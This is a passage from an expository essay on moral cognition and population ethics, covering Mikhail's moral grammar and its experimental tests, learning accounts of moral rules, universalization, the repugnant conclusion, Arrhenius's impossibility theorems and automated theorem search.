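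His four criteria are also hard to use as a rule. The belief that slavery is wrong looks suspect under the second, because by Huemer's own account many cultures have accepted slavery, and the belief favours our practices over theirs. He could answer that the belief fits well with many other intuitions, but he does not say how much fit is enough to outweigh the suspicion. The verdict about Switch seems to pass the last three criteria, since it doesn't obviously favour the person who holds it, their culture or their chances of reproducing. Yet it is the verdict that changes most with the order in which the cases are presented.

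A more exact rule would be to vary the order and wording of every case and give each verdict less weight the more it changes. Anyone could apply this rule, and it relies on hardly any disputed moral claims. But it would not remove a bias that stays the same in every version, and a slave-owner's verdicts might be very stable. The rule also conflicts with Greene's view of the trolley cases. It would treat the more stable verdict against pushing as fairly good evidence and the less stable verdict about the switch as poor evidence, which fits Thomson's later view that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Greene would discount the verdict against pushing because it depends on the use of physical force.

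## A grammar of moral judgement: Mikhail's formal theory and its tests

The philosophers who worked on the trolley problem stated principles and left readers to apply them. John Mikhail tried to specify every step between reading about a case and reaching a verdict, so that someone with no moral sense could in theory follow the steps and get the same answers. In *Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail (2007) turned Rawls's comparison with language into a research programme. He proposed that people have a *moral grammar*, a complex and largely unconscious set of rules and concepts that they use to turn descriptions of acts into moral judgements. He thinks of people as intuitive lawyers who sort acts into categories much like those of criminal and tort law.

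### From a description to a verdict

A typical trolley case describes a switch, a train and some people on a track. It doesn't mention battery or the agent's intentions, so readers must supply these themselves. *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Phelan's review of Mikhail's 2011 book of the same name, sets out the steps readers take to do this, according to Mikhail's theory.

1. Put the events in order of time.
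2. Connect them as causes and effects.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad.
4. Work out what the agent intends. Unless the description suggests otherwise, assume a person of good will who pursues good and avoids evil. The good effect is then the agent's end, the events on the causal path to it are means, and the other effects are side effects.
5. Sort the events into legal categories such as homicide and *battery*, which is harmful or offensive contact without consent.
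6. Apply the rules.

The first five steps produce an *act tree*, a diagram whose trunk runs from the agent's first movement up to the agent's goal, with side effects branching off. The last step uses *deontic rules*, which state what people may, must or must not do. One rule prohibits intentional battery, and another prohibits intentional homicide. The *rescue principle* requires people to prevent a death when they can do so easily and without breaking another rule. The principle of double effect permits an otherwise prohibited act on four conditions: the agent does not directly intend the prohibited part, directly intends only the good effects, does more good than harm, and has no morally better alternative.

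The table runs two familiar cases through the procedure, using the act trees in Mikhail (2017), *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*.

| Step | Bystander throws a switch | Man on a footbridge throws another man off it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The train turns and the five are safe; then it hits one man, who dies | The agent touches the man and throws him; the train hits him; the five are safe and he dies |
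| Cause | Turning the train saves the five and also leads to the collision | The collision saves the five and also kills the man |
| Good and bad | Good: five people live. Bad: the collision and the death | Good: five people live. Bad: the touching, the throw, the collision and the death |
| Intention | Means: throwing the switch, turning the train. Side effects: the collision, the death | Means: the touching, the throw, the collision. Side effect: the death |
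| Legal category | One battery and one homicide, both side effects | Three batteries as means, and one homicide as a side effect |
| Verdict | Permissible, by double effect | Impermissible, as intentional battery |

The rescue principle doesn't settle either case, because both ways of saving the five involve a battery and a homicide. The cases differ in where the collision falls on the tree. In the bystander case, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, before it reaches the one man, so hitting him cannot be the means of saving them.

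In the footbridge case, the man's death counts as a side effect because the plan would work just as well if he survived the collision. Foot's trapped explorers could likewise call the fat man's death a side effect, but under Mikhail's rules that would not excuse them, because blowing a man to pieces is a battery, and the battery is a means to their escape whether or not his death is.

Foot's hospital gas case, her main objection to double effect, is harder for the theory to explain. Mikhail's rules seem to permit making the gas, because the lethal fumes are only a side effect, but Foot thought it wrong. Either her verdict is unusual or the list of rules is incomplete. The procedure is at least explicit enough that a critic can find the conflict by following its steps.

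Other parts of the procedure are less complete than they look. By Mikhail's provisional definition, if one act comes before a different act and results in it, the person has knowingly done the later act by doing the earlier one. Phelan points out that, on this definition, a child who hits a ball for the first time and breaks the neighbour's window has broken it knowingly. Mikhail avoids such cases by assuming that every agent in his examples knows what the effects will be, but in ordinary life, finding out what somebody knew is often the hardest part of judging what they did.

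### Principles people use and principles they state

Mikhail distinguishes *operative principles*, which produce a person's verdicts, from *express principles*, which the person offers when asked to justify those verdicts. Hauser, Young and Cushman illustrate a similar distinction with baseball. A fielder can run to the right spot to catch a fly ball without knowing the equation for its path, and the equation would help him little during the game. One participant in Mikhail's trolley experiments described their reaction as intuitive and "not logically justifiable".

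To show that people use a principle they cannot state, an experimenter has to measure both their verdicts and their explanations. Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied children's moral development, had collected explanations and assumed that the principles people stated produced their judgements. Haidt had found people who could not explain why sibling incest was wrong, but had not shown that their verdicts depended on any principle more complex than "incest is wrong".

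Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, measured both. They tested three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. For each principle, they used six pairs of scenarios that differed, as far as possible, only in the relevant feature. In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a boxcar, which saves five people.

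- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, and does not. Comparing him with Evan tests the action principle.
- Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever also drops a man in front of it there. This comparison tests the intention principle.
- Frank pushes the man off with his hands. This comparison tests the contact principle.

The 332 participants, all volunteers on a website, rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The researchers then showed each participant up to five pairs of scenarios that the participant had rated differently in the predicted direction, and asked for an explanation of each difference. An explanation was sufficient if it named a real difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings. The percentages below are shares of the 526 explanations, not of people,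 since one person could explain several pairs.

| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in rating | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Smallest and largest difference | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Explanation was sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Participant was unsure how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Participant denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |

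Seventeen of the 18 differences were statistically significant, and the other, a contact pair, went in the predicted direction. People's ratings followed the intention principle, but they usually could not state it, so it fits Mikhail's description of an unconscious rule best. They could usually state the action principle. Some noticed the contact principle but then rejected it. Cushman and colleagues concluded that moral judgement uses several systems, only some of them open to conscious reasoning, and contrasted this with Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism.

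The participants saw each pair side by side when they wrote their explanations, so some may have worked out the action principle only then. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at showing that it took place. The intention effect was also small. Without one pair, in which the difference was 1.12, the average would be 0.32 on a seven-point scale. The principles still differed in how well people explained them after the researchers controlled for the size of the difference, which matters because people might find small differences harder to explain.

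The contact results are a problem for Mikhail's rules, which do not mention contact. Phelan reports that 10 per cent of participants in Mikhail's studies thought it permissible to push a man off a footbridge, while 37 per cent thought it permissible to drop him by throwing a switch. The act tree for pushing contains three batteries and the tree for dropping contains two, because nobody touches the man before he falls. Phelan doubts that people think of the touch as a separate battery that the agent knowingly commits. Even if they do, the rules prohibit both acts, so Mikhail would have to add that more batteries make an act worse to explain the difference.

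### The larger web survey

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected verdicts from about 5,000 visitors to the same website. They analysed only the first case that each person judged, which rules out the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman later found. While 89 per cent thought it permissible for Denise, a passenger, to turn a train away from five people and towards one, only 11 per cent thought it permissible for Frank to shove a heavy man in front of the train.

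Unlike Denise, Frank also touches his victim and exposes him to a new threat. A second pair of cases isolated double effect. In a version of Thomson's loop case, Ned can throw a switch that sends the train towards a heavy man, whose body will slow it enough for the five to escape. Oscar has the same choice, except that the man is standing in front of a heavy object, which will slow the train instead. Ned would therefore be using the man's body as a means of saving the five, while Oscar would not. Fifty-six per cent thought Ned's act permissible, and 72 per cent thought Oscar's was.

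Both differences appeared in every group large enough to test. There were 36 such groups for Denise and Frank, defined by age, sex, religion, education, ethnicity and nationality, and 16 for Ned and Oscar. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on schooling or on belonging to a particular church. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is universal, because although the visitors came from 120 countries, all of them read English, and about 84 per cent of those who judged the first pair were American.

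Hauser and colleagues also studied the explanations of 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's. They set aside 267 explanations that were blank or relied on invented facts, such as the claim that people walking on the tracks are reckless. Of the remaining 330 people, only 30 per cent identified any factual difference between the cases and used it to justify their verdicts. People who had read some moral philosophy did this more often than those who had not, but only 41 per cent of the readers managed it.

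Only 5.8 per cent of people who judged both Ned and Oscar in one session gave them different verdicts, presumably because the two stories look so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had judged one of the two and asked them about the other, an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. After exclusions, 23 explanations were left, and three were sufficient. This is the purest test of whether people can state the principle of double effect, but it rests on very few people.

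The 5.8 per cent figure also doesn't show what people would accept on reflection. Perhaps double effect shapes their verdicts only when they see one case at a time, and they would rather give up the principle than judge Ned and Oscar differently. Or perhaps they are so eager to look consistent that they miss a difference that matters to them.

### Whose verdict should the grammar predict?

Mikhail's rules classify Ned's act as intentional battery and so as impermissible. Phelan reports that 52 per cent of participants in Mikhail's data agreed. Mikhail took the more common answer to each case as the considered judgement that the grammar should explain. Phelan objects that a majority this narrow is not enough to establish a considered judgement, and that speakers of a language hardly ever divide so evenly over whether a sentence is grammatical.

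The web survey strengthens the objection, because most of its respondents gave the opposite answer. Responses also differed by sex, with 49 per cent of men and 61 per cent of women judging Ned's act permissible. By the majority test, the same rules would describe men's moral grammar correctly and women's incorrectly.

The difference between the cases was much more stable. Oscar's act was more widely accepted than Ned's, by 14 percentage points in Mikhail's data and 16 in the web survey. The evidence therefore supports the claim that harming someone as a means counts against an act, but not a rule that such harm makes the act impermissible. A theory that fits these data would have to give each feature a weight and allow people to have different thresholds for judging an act impermissible, whereas a linguist can usually sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

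Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, adds that people's judgements favour the young, relatives and members of their own group. Mikhail's act trees record what happens to people but not who they are. A defender can say that the grammar describes an underlying competence, and that bias and inattention distort people's performance, just as linguists say tiredness distorts speech. But this distinction protects the theory from any evidence unless someone can say in advance which answers are distorted. Martin concludes that either Mikhail has listed the wrong rules or moral thought does not have a grammar of this kind.

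### Do new verdicts require stored rules?

Two arguments persuaded Mikhail that there must be a moral grammar. The first is that people can judge an unlimited number of new cases. They cannot have memorised a verdict for each, so their minds must contain a finite set of rules that generates the verdicts.

The premise is true, but rules are not the only possible explanation. Guarini's neural network also judged new cases without being given a rule, and a person who compares new cases with a prototype can judge any number of them. The argument shows that people have some way of generalising, but it doesn't establish what that way is.

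Hauser, Young and Cushman compare a mother gratuitously hitting her three-year-old son with the son gratuitously hitting his mother. The people and the kind of act are the same, but most people judge the two events very differently. A mind that only counted how often "mother", "son" and "hit" occurred could not tell them apart. The input to moral judgement therefore has to represent who does what to whom, and in the trolley cases also what causes what. Act trees are a good way of recording this.

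Mikhail uses the same point against Greene, who attributes the verdict on the footbridge to an emotional reaction. Greene's brain-imaging studies found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people read about certain harmful acts. Mikhail noticed that 22 of the 25 acts were batteries or murders, and that the other three were also recognised crimes or legal wrongs. Before people can be horrified by a battery, they have to understand that someone is committing one. Greene could accept this and still hold that the emotion produces the verdict, so the two theories may describe different stages of the same process.

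But people also need to follow causes and intentions when nothing moral is at stake. Someone watching a cook can tell that cracking the eggs is a means to an omelette and that the mess on the counter is a side effect. As the bowling-pin example suggested, the distinction between acting and omitting affects non-moral judgements too. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also does, and they present evidence that both distinctions affect moral judgements through these non-moral ones. If so, the trunk and branches of the act tree come from a general ability to understand actions, and only the last steps are specifically moral.

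The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob made a broader criticism in 2007. After reviewing the evidence, they argued that grammatical concepts are of limited value for studying whether moral competence is a separate module of the mind, whether it has the layered structure of a grammar, or whether moral differences between cultures work like the differences between languages. The more sympathetic commentary *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* calls the research plausible and worthwhile but finds no evidence for a specialised moral faculty.

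Mikhail's rules predict which acts people will call impermissible, but they also do not explain what it is to think an act impermissible. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* argues that he has not shown how the processes he describes produce an "ought". Classifying an act is different from feeling that one ought not to do it. A law student, for example, can learn to label an act as battery under a foreign legal code without feeling bound by the code.

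### Could children learn the rules?

Mikhail also argues that children acquire moral distinctions too quickly, and from too little instruction, to have learned them all. This argument is again modelled on one from linguistics. English speakers say "Frank's foolish" and "Frank is more foolish than Joe is", but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this restriction, yet according to Hauser, Young and Cushman they never break it, which suggests that they are born with some relevant principle. Parents seldom explain the difference between means and side effects either, and Cushman and Greene report that some characteristic patterns of moral judgement appear by early childhood.

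The philosopher Shaun Nichols answers that children hear enough to infer such distinctions, if they reason well about statistics. May (2023), in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the main idea with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every result is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but the six-sided one is the best guess. It had a one-in-six chance of producing each number that came up, compared with one in ten for the ten-sided die, so over 12 rolls it was about 460 times as likely to give exactly that series. If there was one die of each size, the probability that the friend picked the six-sided one is about 83 per cent. The example illustrates Nichols's *size principle*, which is to prefer the smallest of the nested hypotheses that fit the evidence.

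A rule against breaking toys is smaller, in this sense, than a rule against breaking them or letting them get broken. Suppose a child starts out thinking the two rules equally likely, and that half of all violations of the broader rule would consist of letting a toy get broken. Each complaint about active breaking is twice as probable under the narrower rule. After five such complaints, and none about letting a toy get broken, the odds favour the narrower rule by 32 to 1. The same reasoning can lead a learner to the principle of double effect, because the outcomes people bring about intentionally are a subset of those they foresee. For example, one child may make a classmate cry to create a diversion, while another may make a classmate cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. A learner who has heard complaints only about the first kind of case should infer a rule that covers only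 that kind.

The inference depends on how parents choose what to complain about. If they notice active breaking because it is conspicuous, and would rarely mention the alternative whatever the rule was, the child can learn almost nothing about the rule from five complaints. May reports that recorded conversations with children suggest they often hear only about what they themselves should or shouldn't do. Nichols needs this pattern of evidence, but it doesn't show why parents talk that way.

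Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) tested whether people reason like this, in experiments summarised in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016). Participants saw examples of acts that broke an unfamiliar rule, then decided whether other acts broke it too. When the examples described someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome.

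Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in fact needed only a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle alone does not explain this, since on the assumptions above one example gives odds of only 2 to 1. An innate bias towards rules about actions would explain it, but Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have learned an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what kind of hypothesis to expect. Someone who has opened many bags of marbles and found that each contained a single colour will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag from just one. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules, most of them about actions, will expect the next to be about actions too.

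These experiments make learning a serious alternative to innateness, but they do not show how children first acquire such rules, because the adult participants already have many rules. The learner in Nichols's theory must also begin with concepts such as agent, cause and intention, and with a set of candidate rules. A nativist can say that these are innate. A nativist can also point out that a rule against breaking toys is much simpler than the law of self-defence or negligence, which people seem to grasp at least roughly. May adds that many ordinary wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or foreseeable side effects, so children must learn many broad rules as well as narrow ones.

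A compromise may fit the evidence best. Hauser, Young and Cushman suggested that all cultures share certain principles but differ in a few settings, such as when killing is allowed. *Moral Nativism* (2017) finds little support for such settings, but holds that how easily people learn moral rules suggests the brain is somehow prepared to learn them.

Nichols also argues that if people infer the difference between doing and allowing by sound statistical reasoning, critics such as Singer and Greene cannot dismiss it as the product of a crude emotional reflex. This defends the way people learn the rule more than the rule itself. As May observes, the child's evidence is mainly what parents and society count as a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics.

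### What if everybody did that?

Mikhail's act trees describe one agent's act and its effects. People sometimes condemn an act that has no bad effects because it would be disastrous if everyone did it. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and colleagues published a model of this kind of judgement, which they call *universalization*.

In their main experiment, people read about a lake where holidaymakers fish. A new, more powerful hook comes on the market. The fish would survive if a few people used it but disappear if many did. One man decides to use it. The researchers varied how many others would like to use the hook, while keeping the man's action and its outcome the same. Participants were more willing to accept his decision when few others were interested. In a separate study, children judged similarly.

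The model compares what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the act felt free to do it with what would happen if nobody did it. Suppose that the fish survive as long as no more than seven people use the hook. If the man and two others want to use it and all feel free to, three people will use it and the fish will survive. If he and 15 others want to, 16 people will use it and the lake will lose all its fish. In both situations he is the only one who actually uses the hook, so the fish survive.

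A model that looks only at actual consequences gives the same answer in both cases. So does Mikhail's list of rules, because using a hook is neither battery nor homicide, and the effects on the tree are the same. An added rule against using the hook would apply whether or not anyone else was interested. The list had no way to make a verdict depend on what other people want to do, even if they never do it.

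The verdict also depends on how one describes the act. "Using the new hook" is harmful if everyone interested does it, while "using the new hook when nobody else does" is not. Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will a principle as a universal law has the same problem. Levine and colleagues avoided it by specifying the act and the number of interested people in each story, but someone judging a real case must first choose a description.

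Levine and colleagues later placed universalization within a wider theory, *resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism is the view that an act is right if it conforms to rules or arrangements that the people affected would agree to. On this theory, people use shortcuts to approximate the agreement, because reaching one takes time and imagining a full negotiation takes effort. They may follow a familiar rule, add up the consequences, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or imagine a brief bargain between the parties. More effort is justified when the case is more unusual and the stakes are higher. In a 2025 paper, Levine and a larger group proposed that AI systems should choose among such shortcuts in the same way, because consulting everyone affected by each decision would be too slow.

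The theory could explain why people keep to a simple rule in one case and make an exception in another. For example, they might make an exception for someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire, because it takes little thought to work out that the owner would presumably have agreed. But the theory has so many shortcuts that it can fit almost any verdict after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to predict, before seeing the verdicts, which shortcut people will use given the stakes and the time available.

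## Population ethics: stating the intuitions as axioms and deriving contradictions

*Population ethics* is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Much of it consists of general conditions and proofs rather than judgments about individual cases. The British philosopher Derek Parfit set its agenda in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He noticed that many large decisions change who will be born. If a country uses up its resources, the people living there in 200 years will have worse lives. But most of them would never have existed under another policy, so using up the resources has not made them worse off.

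Parfit looked for a theory, which he called "Theory X", that would explain what is wrong with such a policy without having unacceptable implications elsewhere. Adding up everyone's welfare explains it, but leads to what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*: for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ryberg (1996) reported in *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* that philosophers had proposed several candidates for Theory X, none of them convincing.

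### The mere addition paradox

The repugnant conclusion does not depend on adding up welfare. In Parfit's *mere addition paradox*, it follows from judgements that many people accept whether or not they care about totals. The paradox compares three populations, with welfare measured on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
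|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 70 | 140,000 | 70 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more welfare and no inequality. But A seems better than B, because everyone in A has an excellent life. If "better than" is transitive, the last two judgements imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the first.

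If we give up the judgement that A is better than B, and accept that A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. We can then repeat the steps from B, adding 2,000 people at 14 and then putting everyone at 49. Each round doubles the population and lowers average welfare by 30 per cent.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 70 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 49 |
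| 5 | 32,000 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 2.8 |
| 13 | 8,192,000 | 0.97 |

Each population is better than the one before, so by transitivity a population of eight million people with lives barely worth living is better than one of 1,000 people with excellent lives. This is a problem for non-utilitarians too. As the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out, most people think we have some obligation to make the world better when doing so violates no rights and breaks no promises, so they need to know which outcomes are better.

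### A theorem in three steps

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned paradoxes like this one into *impossibility theorems*, proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on a list. An early one, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), showed that any welfare-based ranking that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. He later collected six theorems in a manuscript called *Population Ethics*. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives short proofs of all six. The second is the easiest to follow and has three conditions.

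- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size and there is no inequality within either, the one with the higher welfare is better.
- *Dominance addition*: if we make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good as before.
- *Inequality aversion*: take a group of people at a high level of welfare and choose two lower levels. If enough other people are at the lowest level, it is at least as good to put everyone at the middle one.

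If betterness is transitive, these conditions imply the repugnant conclusion.

| Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | |
| 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | at least as good, by dominance addition |
| 1,001,000 people at 2 | at least as good, by inequality aversion |
| 1,001,000 people at 3 | better, by egalitarian dominance |

A million is only an example. Inequality aversion guarantees that some number is large enough, and the proof works whatever that number is.

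This proof also answers an objection that blocks the 13 rounds. Someone might hold that A and A+ cannot be compared, so neither is better. Then A+ is "not worse" than A, but we cannot chain such judgements together. Thomas's proof uses dominance addition only once, so it still shows, with the weaker version of the condition, that the 1,000 excellent lives are not at least as good as the huge population.

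### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that every transitive ranking of populations, including those nobody has thought of yet, must violate one of the three conditions or imply the repugnant conclusion. A counterexample refutes only one theory, and its defenders can amend that theory or invent another. The table shows which condition each of four theories violates, or whether it implies the repugnant conclusion.

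| Theory | How it ranks populations | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Total | by the sum of welfare | accepts the repugnant conclusion |
| Average | by welfare per person | dominance addition |
| Critical level | by the sum of each person's welfare minus 30 | dominance addition |
| Excellence first | by the total welfare of people above 90, using everyone else's only to break ties | inequality aversion |

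No Theory X can keep all three conditions and avoid the repugnant conclusion, whereas a philosopher who amended a principle in the trolley literature could hope that the next version would withstand counterexamples.

*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) considers a worse problem for those who accept the repugnant conclusion, the *very repugnant conclusion*. Adding up welfare implies that a population of 1,000 people in agony at −100 and 200,001 people at 1 is better than 1,000 people at 100, because its total is 100,001 rather than 100,000. One could accept the original conclusion and reject this one, perhaps because suffering matters more than happiness. Arrhenius therefore built a theorem from egalitarian dominance and four other conditions.

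- *General non-extreme priority*: a slight benefit to one person, however badly off, matters no more than giving enough other people very good lives instead of barely good ones.
- *Non-elitism*: it is at least as good to make one well-off person slightly worse off if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- *Weak non-sadism*: for some number of terrible lives, adding any number of people with good lives instead is at least as good.
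- *Weak quality addition*: whatever population already exists, there are some numbers of excellent and of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones.

Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. Weak quality addition lets the number of terrible lives depend on the population that already exists. Arrhenius chose that number, then enlarged the existing population by a group whose size depended on it, and assumed the number still worked. Thomas repaired the theorem by proving a slightly weaker conclusion, which he thinks is not much less repugnant, though he says the difference is not easy to understand.

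That remark points to a drawback of the method. People have intuitions about the plain sentences in these lists, but the proofs use exact versions in which the order of "for any" and "there is" matters, so someone may find a plain sentence compelling without accepting the axiom. Thomas notes that in some of Arrhenius's informal statements of general non-extreme priority, the number of people who must benefit depends on who else exists, and that the proofs fail on that reading.

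### Which condition to drop

An impossibility theorem shows that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight responses, including rejecting transitivity, revising the notion of a life worth living, and accepting the conclusion.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued for giving up transitivity, which would let us keep all our judgements about particular populations. Arrhenius replies that one can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The restated theorems imply that in some situations every available act is wrong, so giving up transitivity does little to help anyone who has to choose.

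Another response is to deny that a series of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a barely good one. Inequality aversion is plausible largely because the steps between welfare levels are small; Thomas compares one step to the pleasure of a gram of chocolate. If no finite number of such steps connects the two kinds of life, the "excellence first" theory looks less arbitrary. Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, tries to answer this response with versions of the theorems that involve uncertain outcomes and do not need small steps.

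The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that the theorems show population ethics to be in trouble. He points out that a satisfactory theory doesn't have to let some people's happiness make up for other people's suffering unless one already thinks it can. This is a good answer to the 2011 theorem, which relies on such trade-offs, but it doesn't help with the three-condition theorem, whose proof works even if nobody suffers.

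Huemer, who trusts formal intuitions such as transitivity more than most other intuitions, argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that the intuition against the repugnant conclusion is among the best candidates for revision. He treats Parfit's argument, which Parfit saw as a paradox, as a proof of the conclusion. In 2021 the economist Stéphane Zuber and a large group of philosophers and economists took the more modest position, in a joint statement, that theories of population ethics should not be required to avoid the repugnant conclusion. One of them, the economist Dean Spears, made the same point in a comment on Thornley's paper, writing that without that requirement "a satisfactory population ethics is possible!" Thornley agreed that a theory that implies the repugnant conclusion could still be satisfactory.

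Their position seems right as a rule for the debate. If every theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion, one intuition is exempt from revision and any conflict has to be resolved by revising the others. Dominance addition deserves no exemption either. It seems harmless, but some people will reasonably reject it once they see what it implies. Reflective equilibrium is one way to choose which condition to drop, but two people who use it could choose differently.

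### What people think about populations

Most of these conditions began as philosophers' own intuitions. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied other people's intuitions through nine experiments with 5,776 participants. They examined whether people weigh happiness and suffering equally, whether they care more about total or average welfare, and whether they count people who do not yet exist.

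On average, participants gave suffering more weight than happiness. They thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which supports the idea behind dominance addition. But they preferred populations with higher average happiness as well as those with higher total happiness, and these preferences can conflict. Caviola and colleagues found that participants even thought it better to add new suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. For example, adding 1,000 people at −50 to 1,000 people at −100 raises the average from −100 to −75. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

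Reflection therefore moved people towards the theory that implies the repugnant conclusion. This gives some support to Zuber's group, but preferring the higher total in one comparison is much weaker than accepting the conclusion. The results are also averages across participants, so the people who cared about total welfare may not have been the ones who cared about average welfare.

The theorems imply that if a person accepts all three of Thomas's conditions and still rejects the repugnant conclusion, no transitive ranking can match everything they believe. An investigator could build a model that fits most of that person's judgements, but the misfits would come from an inconsistency in the judgements rather than a feature missing from the model.

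### Searching for theorems by computer

Arrhenius and others found their theorems by thinking about one list of conditions at a time. Researchers in *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have used computers for part of this work. The field's most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin proved that the general theorem follows from the case of two people and three options, and used a computer to check that case.

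Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, searched for new theorems. They studied how a person who ranks single outcomes should rank sets of outcomes, when one member of the set will happen and nobody knows which. Two principles seem obvious. *Dominance* holds that adding an outcome better than every member of a set makes the set better, and adding one worse than every member makes it worse. *Independence* holds that if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse the order. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both principles when there are six or more outcomes.

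The short proof uses six outcomes, numbered from 1, the best, to 6, the worst. The two principles together imply that any set is as good as the pair of its best and worst members, so adding or removing outcomes in between doesn't change the set's value.

1. Suppose {3} is better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle makes {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second set is the first plus something better than all its members, so dominance makes it better.
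2. Suppose instead that {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}. Then it is better than {4}. Adding 1 to both and filling in makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}, although the first set only adds something worse.

A computer could not check this by trying every ranking, because six outcomes form 63 sets, and there are about 10 to the power of 97 ways to rank them. Geist and Endriss instead wrote the problem as a formula built from 4,005 statements, such as "this set is at least as good as that one". They gave it to a *SAT solver*, a program that checks whether any assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies the formula. The solver took about five seconds to show that none does. They also proved that, for axioms of a certain logical form, an impossibility for a small number of outcomes holds for every larger number.

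They then took 20 axioms from the literature and tested every combination, about a million, with up to eight outcomes. At one test per second, this would have taken roughly 100 days. Adding axioms to an inconsistent set cannot make it consistent, and the program used this to save time, finishing in about a day. It found 312,432 inconsistent combinations, about 30 per cent. These reduce to 84 minimal theorems, in which every axiom is needed for the contradiction. Some of the 84 were new, and one showed that four axioms conflict, although economists had claimed in 2000 that they were consistent. Another researcher had corrected that claim in 2003 without proving the conflict.

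This method is fully systematic, but it covers only the 20 axioms that somebody put in. It also would not carry over directly to Arrhenius's conditions. One of them, inequality aversion, requires a large enough number of people but sets no upper limit on that number, so a search through populations up to a fixed size could miss it.

### Checking arguments about populations

A *proof assistant*, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, does not have that limitation. In *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) used one called Isabelle to confirm that the three judgements in the mere addition paradox are inconsistent if betterness is transitive, and to find a model in which all three are true if it is not. They also tested weaker assumptions, and found that the judgements are consistent if one only forbids circles in which each outcome is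 strictly better than the next. On two of their three definitions of "better", the judgements are also consistent if strict betterness is transitive but "at least as good as" is not.

That last result is surprising, since the contradiction between A, B and A+ used only strict betterness. It holds because Parent and Benzmüller treated each population as a description that can be true of several possible worlds, and applied transitivity to the worlds. If A, A+ and B are each a single outcome, the contradiction returns. The computer's reasoning is correct, but a philosopher has to decide whether the formal version represents the original problem.

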